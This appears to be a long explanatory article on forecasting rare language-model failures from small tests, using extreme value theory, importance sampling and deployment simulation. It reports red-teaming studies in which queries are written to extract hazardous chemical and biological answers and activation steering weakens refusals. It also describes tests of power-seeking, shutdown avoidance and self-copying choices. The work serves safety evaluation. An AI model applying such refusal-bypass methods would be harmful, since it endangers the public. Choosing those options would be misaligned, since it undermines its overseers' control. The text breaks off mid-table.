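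Ability with AI was also only moderately correlated with ability without it, with a main estimate of 0.34 and a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.54. At 0.34, testers from the top 1% in solo ability would average only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in ability with AI. In a subsample with more solo questions per person, the correlation was 0.64, which would raise that figure to 1.7. Either way, a developer who recruits subject experts will miss many of the people who would get the most from the model. Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose prompts took account of what the model was likely to know did better with AI, but no better without it. They caution that this doesn't establish cause and effect.

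Testing a model on its own can also be misleading. By themselves, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and Llama 39%, but the gap shrank to about six points when people used them. People also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone.

Experience appears to help a little. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier than for recent users. The difference was 3 points within the same kinds of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for the model, type of use and country. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Early adopters may have been more capable from the start, and the data exclude people who gave up, so practice may explain only part of the difference.

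### A few users make most of the attempts

Differences in volume are much larger and easier to measure. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied requests to models on Alibaba's cloud service. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients made 90% of the requests. For a reasoning model, 10 of 25,913 clients made half of them.

Because so few clients make most of the requests, the requests reflect less variety in skill. Suppose each client has its own success probability and the forecaster wants the average over all requests. Even if the 29 largest clients each made an equal share of their 90% of requests, that average would be as uncertain as one from about 36 equally active clients. A developer needs random samples of both clients and requests. A sample of 50 clients would have a better than even chance of including none of the 29. A sample of requests would include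 them, but would contain little from the other 2,383 clients, one of whom might be the most skilled.

But a client isn't always a person. Xiang and colleagues count an application such as a chatbot as one client, even if it passes on queries from thousands of people. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) counted 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of another platform in a year, or more than 19,000 each on average. A small number of very heavy users raised that average, and most users sent relatively few requests. Nixon and colleagues suspect that automated applications, proxy services or agents account for some of the heaviest use.

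Use is less concentrated where every account belongs to an identified employee. Among 2,635 users of a tool for searching patient records at Duke University's hospitals, the fifth who used it most accounted for 59% of the tasks (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*).

Heavy users may also use more computation on each query. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares subscribers on the same paid plan by how much reasoning the model did for them. A user at the 95th percentile received seven times as much as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee received 15 times as much as the typical subscriber, and more than five times as much per message. If more reasoning raises the chance of success, the users who make the most attempts also have better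 odds on each one, and a simple average misses this positive covariance.

### When users try the same things

If 20 people paste the same query into a model, their attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so they count as fewer than 20 independent draws.

Extreme value theory measures this with the extremal index, θ, a number between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits the statistician Ross Leadbetter with the formal definition, which followed earlier work by others on the largest values of dependent sequences. With dependence, the distribution of the largest value becomes approximately:

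chance that the best of n scores at most x ≈ F(x)^(n × θ)

The extremal index, θ, is one divided by the average number of extreme values in a cluster (*The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load*, 2015). If extreme results come in clusters of 20 on average, θ is 1/20, and a million attempts are equivalent to 50,000 independent ones.

Clustering leaves the expected number of successes unchanged but makes it more likely that there are none. With a success probability of 1 in 100,000, a million attempts give ten expected successes. If the attempts are independent, at least one success is practically certain. If they succeed or fail together in clusters of 20, the chance of at least one is 39%.

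The effect on the top score again depends on the tail of the distribution. In the earlier comparison, reducing a million draws to 50,000 lowers the landmark from 154 to 133 for the normal distribution, from 200 to 157 for the exponential and from 3,162 to 707 for the Pareto. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will overestimate the record.

The same mistake makes a test look more reassuring than it is. By the rule of three, 300,000 independent failures put the success probability below 1 in 100,000. If the test consisted of clusters of 20 near-identical queries, it would provide about as much evidence as 15,000 independent attempts, and the upper limit would rise to 1 in 5,000.

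The Duke study gives some idea of how often people repeat their own and each other's prompts. Its 80,465 tasks used 46,485 distinct prompts, so about 42% of tasks reused an earlier prompt, and users had saved 752 tasks to use again. These figures don't give an extremal index directly, because the same prompt applied to a different patient's record may produce a new result. Nixon and colleagues found another sign of dependence in one popular model, where many users became active at the same times. They suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications could be responsible. If one person spreads work over several accounts to get around usage limits, counting accounts overstates the number of independent users.

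The extremal index works best when dependence fades with distance, as when one day's rainfall affects the next day's but not the next year's. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) explains that such weakly dependent values behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and that no general theory covers stronger dependence. Users of one AI model all share its knowledge gaps and safeguards, however far apart they are. If the model lacks a fact that every approach requires, a million different queries can fail for the same reason.

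### When one user's method reaches the rest

Users can also raise the number of successes by copying a method that works. In the example of a million users with eleven expected successes, a skilled user might publish a method that raises anyone's success probability to 1 in 1,000 per attempt. If 1% of the other users adopt it and make ten more attempts each, they add about 100 expected successes, or about 10,000 if all of them do.

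An average can then be a poor forecast. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone publishes the method and everyone adopts it. The expected number of successes is about 510, but the actual number will probably be close to either 11 or 10,000. A developer would learn more from separate estimates of the chance that a method spreads and the number of successes if it does.

On tasks where users can build on each other's work, sharing can also raise the record. Suppose each attempt to speed up a program improves it by a random amount that follows an exponential distribution with an average of one point. In a million separate attempts from the same starting version, the best improvement averages about 14 points. If users instead adopt the best version after every 100,000 attempts and build on it, the total improvement after ten rounds averages about 121 points with the same number of attempts.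 This assumes that improvements stay equally easy to find. In practice they usually get harder to find, so the gain would be smaller.

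## Forecasting the most effective query from a small sample

Jones and colleagues developed the Gumbel-tail method, which uses the success probabilities of a few hundred test queries to forecast how effective the public's best query will be. The method fits a line to the highest probabilities and extends it.

### From ten scores to a forecast

The tester takes m queries from the same source as the queries the public will send, and measures the success probability p of each. If success means producing one particular sentence, a developer can calculate p exactly. The model computes a probability for each token given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, even if it is one in a billion. If success is defined more broadly, the tester usually has to run each query many times and count the successes.

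The tester then converts each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = -log(-log p)

A p of one in a million gives a score of -2.63, one in a thousand gives -1.93, 50% gives 0.37 and 90% gives 2.25. Because the score can be any number, every forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Only the ten highest scores matter from here on. If a query has the i-th highest score of m, roughly i/(m + 1) of all queries should score at least as high. Ordinary regression fits a line to the ten points:

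log(share of queries scoring at least this high) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores. To forecast the best of n queries, the tester sets the share to 1/n and solves for the score:

forecast score = -(log n + b)/a

Reversing the first conversion, p = exp(-exp(-score)), gives the forecast success probability.

The straight line is the Gumbel-type tail from the previous section, with the shape parameter fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. They argue that searching through more queries is also a kind of optimization. Experiments are still needed to show whether real scores follow a straight line.

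### An example with 999 queries

Suppose a tester measures 999 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The table shows four of those scores, followed by three forecasts.

| | Share of queries at least this effective | Success probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth-best test query | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | -2.44 |
| Fifth-best | 1 in 200 | 1 in 19,400 | -2.29 |
| Second-best | 1 in 500 | 1 in 3,150 | -2.09 |
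| Best test query | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | -1.93 |
| Forecast | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | -1.42 |
| Forecast | 1 in 100,000 | 8.3% | -0.91 |
| Forecast | 1 in 1,000,000 | 22% | -0.40 |

The tenth-best query succeeds with probability 10^-5 and the best with probability 10^-3, so a query that is ten times as rare has an exponent 0.6 times as large. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again, which gives 10^-1.8 for the best of 10,000 queries and 10^-1.08 for the best of 100,000. A tester who ran each of the 999 queries once would have had at least a 98% chance of seeing no success.

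A forecast based on ten points depends heavily on the highest one. If the best test query had succeeded 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast for the best of 100,000 queries would be 43%. If it had done no better than the second-best, the forecast would be 4%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and their method doesn't give a margin of error for its forecasts.

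### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, the highest success probability among n queries, which they read directly from the line. In the example, it is 8.3% for 100,000 queries.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose success probability is above a threshold. The tester forecasts it by reading the line in the other direction, from a score to a share. In the example, a threshold of 50% gives a share of about one query in 32 million.

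The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one success when each query gets a single attempt. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues draw n success probabilities at random, using the test itself for ordinary queries and the line for any query too rare for the test to contain. For 100,000 queries in the example, the expected number of successes is about 0.9 and the aggregate risk is 58%, even though the most effective query would probably succeed only one time in twelve.

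### Tests with hazardous substances

The main experiments used 19 questions about hazardous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues removed any query that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real user who needed help would not know that word.

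Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of worst-query risk on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, where success meant the model producing one fixed sentence. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then checked the forecast against the actual highest score. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses that curve to estimate the extremes.

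The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250, for the baseline. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. It hardly changed the baseline's error, because a better estimate of the average query does little to help predict the extreme ones.

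Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude because some misses were very large. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of more than 2,000. Each set of 100,000 queries can supply only one non-overlapping pair of samples with 900 and 90,000 queries. With 19 questions and four models, the 86% is therefore based on at most 76 independent forecasts.

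The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline underestimated it 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. However, the Gumbel-tail method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds, and even a perfect forecast of that level would underestimate the worst-query risk about 63% of the time. The method is therefore more biased towards overestimates than comparing 34% with 50% suggests.

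Jones and colleagues tested behaviour frequency using success-probability thresholds of 10% to 90%. Whole sentences were rarely that likely, so they used the probability of the key word after the model had already produced the start of the sentence. This matches real use only if a user can write the beginning of the model's answer for it. The error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 orders for the baseline. Averaging the forecasts from 1,000 different test sets halved the Gumbel-tail error, but a developer with only one test set can't do that.

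For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.1 orders of magnitude at 10,000 queries and 1.4 at 500,000, compared with 2.3 and 2.7 for the baseline. Error grew slowly as the number of queries increased, which is encouraging for longer extrapolations. But Jones and colleagues had only 100,000 queries per question, so they reused queries to simulate the larger populations. A real population of 500,000 would contain new queries, some of which might be more effective than any in the pool.

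### When success means a real answer

All the results so far come from output probabilities for fixed text. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls such measures hand-crafted proxies for a query's risk.

Jones and colleagues did a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times if fewer than ten queries had succeeded, and counted an answer as successful if the key word appeared anywhere in it. They excluded any question for which a query in an initial set of 100 had worked at least half the time. Forecasts for the best of up to 10,000 queries, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the best query in the larger set would be no better than the best in the sample gave an error of 0.47 orders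 of magnitude.

The average error in the probability was 17 percentage points according to the paper's main text and 12 according to its appendix. When the best query passed 50% only in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

This is much more accurate than the fixed-sentence forecasts, but the task was easier. With 100 runs, the smallest measurable non-zero rate is 1%, so neither the forecast nor the actual value could be a millionth or a billionth, as they can for a fixed sentence. The extrapolation was also at most a hundredfold.

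Sampling noise also inflates the measured success rate of the apparent best query. If all 10,000 queries had a 1% chance of success, the luckiest would succeed six or seven times in 100 runs and look six or seven times as effective as it was. Comparing one set of noisy estimates with another doesn't reveal this error, but a tester could correct it by running the top queries again.

Checking for a key word is also a lenient test of success. Angell and colleagues used a trained judge instead and again found that estimates for individual queries, combined with extreme value theory, could predict the risk from unseen queries. They also found that harmless-looking changes in a query's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing only a handful of phrasings may miss the effective ones.

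### Choosing the misaligned option

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. They had Claude write about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model for a product) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They combined these with 107 two-option questions, each with one option that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own files elsewhere. They again used output probabilities, taking the probability the model gave to that option as the success probability.

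The forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. But there was little to forecast when the model already chose the misaligned option under some test prompt. On questions where no test prompt had raised the probability above 50%, the forecast's advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points against the baseline's 18. When Jones and colleagues averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

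The table gives the errors for the main tests in orders of magnitude. The log-normal baseline is the comparison in every test except the sampled test, which uses the best test query.

| Quantity forecast | What counted as success | Source of p | Gumbel-tail error | Comparison error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | One fixed sentence | Output probabilities | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | A key word after a fixed opening | Output probabilities | 0.8 | 3.7 |
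| Aggregate risk | One fixed sentence | Output probabilities | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk | The key word anywhere in the answer | Sampled answers | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Worst-query risk | The misaligned option | Output probabilities | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The errors are not directly comparable between rows because the probabilities covered very different ranges. The error in the last row is small mainly because the probabilities were already high.

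Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts this rough could improve a decision. A tester with a fixed budget could buy either many queries written by a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many written by a better one. The forecasts picked the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

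### Why the line usually runs too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the method's errors come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score that actually occurs in a larger set of n queries:

forecast - actual highest ≈ rank term + curvature term - occupancy term

The rank term comes from not knowing how rare the ten best test queries are, and it exists even if the true tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the best of 999 queries as a 1-in-1,000 query. Its true rarity varies from one test to the next and averages about 1 in 1,780 on the logarithmic scale the method uses. For the tenth-best, the method assumes 1 in 100, and the average is about 1 in 105. The line is therefore fitted as if the rise in score between the two came from a tenfold increase in rarity, when the typical increase is about seventeenfold,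 so it overestimates the improvement from each further query.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the average size of this error for a straight tail and confirmed it by simulating a million trials for each distance. The table compares the forecast with the true level that one query in n exceeds.

| Public queries per test query | Average excess in the score | Equivalent error in the number of queries |
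|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.37 units | 4 times too many |
| 100 | 2.10 units | 8 times too many |
| 1,000 | 2.84 units | 17 times too many |

One unit is the rise in score when the number of queries grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In the example, a tester who wants a forecast for 100,000 queries would on average get the score appropriate to about 820,000. The forecast would be about 21% when the true value is 8%.

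The first version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* called this the safety-favourable direction. The current version points out that the size of the excess depends on the method's settings and the tail, so a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that assigning slightly different shares to the ten scores removes the average bias exactly, but random error remains and some individual forecasts are still far off. They inferred the i/(m + 1) rule from a graph by Jones and colleagues, who don't state which shares they assigned.

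### Bends in the tail and missing kinds of query

The curvature term appears when the true tail isn't straight. If scores rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, the line overshoots. For example, if a separate filter randomly blocks half of a model's harmful answers, no query can succeed more than 50% of the time, so scores can't exceed 0.37, but the line keeps rising. If scores instead rise faster and faster, the line undershoots. More test queries usually help with mild curvature, because the ten best are then closer to the part of the tail that the tester wants to forecast.

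The occupancy term is the most worrying for a developer. It appears when a rare kind of query is much more effective than the rest and the test includes no queries of that kind. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works nine times in ten. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the trick, while a population of 100,000 queries will include about ten that use it. If the other queries are those in the earlier example, the tester will forecast an 8% success rate for the best query when its actual rate is 90%.

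A better way of fitting the line would not help, because the common queries may carry no information about the rare ones. A tester would have to find the trick or know enough about the model to suspect that it exists.

Schwarzer and Niekum also warn about test queries that come from a slightly different source than public queries. Two sources can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the population is large enough. A test set that looks representative on average may therefore be a poor guide to the best query.

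### Real conversations

Whether overestimates or underestimates are more common depends on the queries. Jones and colleagues' queries for each question came from one model following one instruction, so they probably varied less than queries from the public. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They gave prompts marked as toxic to other models and measured the probability that the reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive words.

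The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, 250 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts. This case was chosen to illustrate a large error and was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts.

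An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, and all eleven models were open ones from two families. Still, forecasts that are consistently too low are a serious problem for anyone using the method on public queries. The rank term raises forecasts by an amount that depends only on the method and the scale of the tail. For these prompts, something else lowered them by more, probably a tail that bends upwards or rare prompts unlike those in the test. A developer can't assume that the cautious bias in the experiments on hazardous substances will hold for real users.

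### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of queries into a small test set and a large set that stands in for public use. They forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, measure the squared error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one trial without safeguards against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the training therefore adjusts a query's score only when doing so would lower it. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

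The language-model test was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts, and each larger set had 891. About 0.3% of the prompts came from an automated search for ones that would break the model. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately designed the experiment so that the test set would probably contain none of these (an 87% chance) and the larger set would probably contain at least one (a 94% chance).

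For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the typical error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 0.2. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six, so making a model safer doesn't necessarily make its remaining failures predictable.

Both kinds of training also cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so no realistic number of queries would produce a leak and the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of the idea. It cut the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude and the squared error by a factor of 4.4.

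On the toxic WildChat prompts, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier training runs on the same prompts had ruined the models' replies. The penalty in those runs protected the wrong part of the output.

The training worked on passwords for models of up to 8 billion parameters, though a first run at that size cut the squared error by a factor of only 1.4. After Schwarzer and Niekum made it harder for the model to fail the task and generated new attacks, the training cut the error by a factor of at least 131 at all four sizes they tried. These are still small models, and the measured behaviour was always the choice of a single token.

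A model trained on such a narrow measure might learn to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

The remedy also requires the developer to score very large sets of queries during training, which forecasting was supposed to avoid. Schwarzer and Niekum expect this to be worthwhile when the developer will later need many forecasts from small tests, for example one for each new use of the model.

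### From unwanted behaviour to capability

Neither paper tests the method on difficult tasks that the model is trying to complete. There is some reason to think the method doesn't depend on refusals. Two of the four models in Jones and colleagues' main experiment were base models, which have had no safety training, although the published averages don't show how well the forecasts did for those two models alone. The multiple-choice questions also didn't involve forbidden requests.

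The mathematics also suits tasks with several steps better than one might expect. Suppose a task has L steps, all of which must succeed, and a given query gives each step the same success probability. The probability for the whole task is the one-step probability multiplied by itself L times, so its logarithm is L times as large. The second logarithm turns that multiplication into a subtraction:

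score for the whole task = score for one step - log L

Going from one step to the whole task lowers every query's score by the same amount, so if the scores for one step lie on a straight line, the scores for the whole task lie on a lower line with the same slope. With the slope in the earlier example, matching the best of 100,000 queries on a short task would take the best of about 3.2 billion queries on a task ten times as long. In real tasks, though, one step may be much harder than the rest, and a model can go back and correct a mistake, so the scores for a long task may not lie on a line even if those for a short one do.

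Measuring p is a bigger obstacle. Calculating it from output probabilities takes little compute, but requires knowing in advance the exact text that counts as success. A developer can write down a dangerous sentence, but not a proof that nobody has found. Even when a solution is known, the model could usually succeed with many others.

The tester must then run the task and count successes, and the method loses its main advantage. A query that never succeeds has an estimated p of zero, which has no usable score. The line needs ten points, so at least ten queries must succeed. Measuring success probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with about ten successes each takes 100,000 attempts per query, or 100 million for a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or by importance sampling, which makes rare outputs more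 common and corrects for it afterwards. Dropping weak queries would help with long tasks too, but each remaining query would still need many complete attempts.

For graded tasks, a tester could skip p and fit the line to the grades. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar in a small simulated world, where an agent had ten moves to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. They scored the agent by how far its expected result fell short of the best possible one. Layouts full of traps were too rare to appear in most test sets, so the original forecasts were too low.

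Training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to do better. With a correction added to the forecasts afterwards, training for predictability cut the error by a factor of 52, and training for performance cut it by a factor of 26. The approach still worked when the researchers estimated the scores from as few as one attempt per layout. The method can therefore handle results that depend on a sequence of actions, but ten moves on a grid are far simpler than days of programming or laboratory work. The forecasts were also of the agent's worst results, and the tail of its best results may have a different shape.

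The method doesn't fit skilled users as easily, because it treats a query as a fixed piece of text. A skilled user reads the reply, notices what went wrong and writes something different, so the probability of success depends on how the user works rather than on any one query. A developer could instead measure a success rate for each person, by having several hundred testers each attempt the task many times, and then fit the line to the ten highest rates.

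That would be expensive, and the testers would improve with practice, so each person's p would change while the developer measured it. It also wouldn't solve the occupancy problem, because a trial of that size can miss the few users who have the knowledge that makes the task feasible.

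## Measuring rare outcomes without extrapolating

The Gumbel-tail method extends a line through ten test queries to forecast unobserved results. A developer can instead make the rare outcome more common during the test and correct for the change afterwards, or test a new model on conversations that people had with an earlier one. Both approaches avoid assumptions about the shape of the tail but require assumptions about users.

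### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from an altered model that produces the rare outcome often. Each output then gets a weight that undoes the alteration:

weight = probability of the output under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the successful outputs, divided by the number of outputs drawn. A successful output that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a success.

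Suppose a model agrees to a forbidden request once in 10,000 replies, and half of the replies in which it agrees are harmful. The probability of a harmful reply is then 1 in 20,000, and a test of 1,000 replies has a 95% chance of finding none. Now suppose an altered model agrees half the time but otherwise replies in the same way. Each reply in which it agrees is weighted by the original model's rate of agreeing divided by the altered model's, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Its standard error is about 5% of the true value. Sampling from the original model would take almost 7 million replies to be as precise.

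Suppose the original model also puts the harmful information into a short story three times in 10,000. The true probability of a harmful reply is then 3.5 in 10,000, seven times as high as before. If the altered model never writes such stories, the estimate stays at 1 in 20,000, and its small standard error does not reveal the omission.

If the altered model writes such a story once in 100,000 replies, the estimate is correct on average but useless. About 99 tests in 100 will contain no such story and give an estimate seven times too low. The remaining test will contain a story with a weight of 30, which makes the estimate about 86 times too high.

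### A thousand weighted samples against ten thousand ordinary ones

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They sampled from an altered version of the model, which they created by activation steering, a method that changes the numbers inside a network while it runs. The steering weakened the internal signal associated with refusing.

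The weights can vary enormously for long outputs, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 1,000 tokens 0.99 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight is about 4 in 100,000. If the ratio is 0.98, the weight is about 25,000 times smaller. Angell and colleagues limited this variation by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, since the remaining tokens then have a ratio of one. They also mixed the two models' probabilities at each token, so that the altered model could still produce anything the original could. Even with mixing, a route may be too rare to appear in the sample.

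Researchers tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 313 forbidden requests, without any jailbreak. When limited to their most likely reply, the models answered between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random replies per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply was between 17.9% and 99.5%. Importance sampling, using 1,000 weighted replies per request, gave estimates that mostly agreed with the rates in the 10,000 random replies. In further tests on flattery and invented facts, it needed about a twentieth as many replies as ordinary sampling.

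The comparison left out requests that had no harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, because there was no measured rate to compare with. For Olmo-3-7B, that was 82% of requests. Even a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce only about ten harmful replies in 10,000 attempts, and a count of ten is consistent with true rates from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. The experiment is good evidence that the method saves work on rates that ordinary sampling can also measure, but it provides little evidence about much rarer outcomes. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling. A reworded version of that request had an estimated rate of 0.15%.

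The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on an automatic judge. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Extending it to a conversation would require a second model to simulate the user.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) earlier applied importance sampling to queries rather than replies. They estimated how often a random query would make a particular token the top choice of tiny models with one to four layers. They measured the true probabilities, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion queries, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity,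 and both did better than ordinary sampling.

But importance sampling has to find some queries that produce the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up with similar models, reports that the method often finds none for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Both papers also used artificial query distributions in which the probability of every query is known. Nobody knows these probabilities for the queries that real users write.

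### Multiplying the chances of ever higher scores

Sequential simulation divides a rare event into several more common ones. If a tenth of all answers score above 50, a tenth of those score above 70, and a fifth of those score above 90, then the chance of scoring above 90 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. It is hard to find enough answers above 50 to measure how many of them exceed 70, so the method generates more by making small changes to queries whose answers scored above 50 and keeping each change only if the new answer does too.

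In September, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RareTrap, which uses this method to measure wasteful answers. One test looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and another for ones that repeat themselves almost endlessly. RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models.

Eshra and colleagues define the distribution of queries by generating each one from 200 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula converts these numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a language model, which need not be the one they are testing. The tokens don't have to form a sentence. The simulation moves from one threshold to the next by changing the random numbers slightly, which gives a related query.

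Each run starts with 200 queries and stops if at least 20 of them reach the target. Otherwise it continues to 1,000, keeps the 100 with the highest scores and uses them to generate 900 more that also exceed the lowest score among those 100. It repeats this until the target is within reach. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the stages were:

| Length of answer | Share of the previous stage's answers that reached it |
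|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 0.0335%, or about 1 in 3,000. The run took 3,700 queries. That many random queries would produce only about one answer of that length, giving a standard error of about 90% of the true value. RareTrap's standard error would be about 17% if the samples at each stage were independent, but the real error is larger because the new queries at each stage are variations on the same 100.

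Eshra and colleagues ran 40 such tests on ten open models and reached the target in all of them. They also tested GPT-5.4 for long answers and estimated a rate of 1.3%. The results depended heavily on the source of the queries, as these estimates for answers of at least 20,000 tokens show:

| Model tested | Queries from its own vocabulary | Queries from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
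| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

With its own vocabulary, Nemotron Nano looks far more wasteful than Mistral, but with Qwen's vocabulary it looks less wasteful. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are "controlled reference measures, not … estimates of deployment prevalence". Using the same queries for every model allows a fair comparison on those queries, but it doesn't show how often real users will get an enormous answer.

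The RareTrap paper compares the average of five RareTrap runs with ordinary sampling in four settings, and the average falls within the 95% range each time. The paper claims accuracy only for the probabilities these comparisons cover. Tied scores can bias the estimates, and the current version of RareTrap doesn't correct for this.

Parulekar and Liu used a similar sequence of thresholds to estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, but they changed a model's internal activity instead of its queries. Their method did well when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more. Parulekar and Liu's method also depends on a fitted description of the model's normal internal activity, so errors in that description carry over into the estimate.

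### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer with an earlier model in public use can draw more realistic queries from that model's past conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes a random sample of these conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checks the replies for unwanted behaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI can apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

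In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

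The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table gives five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
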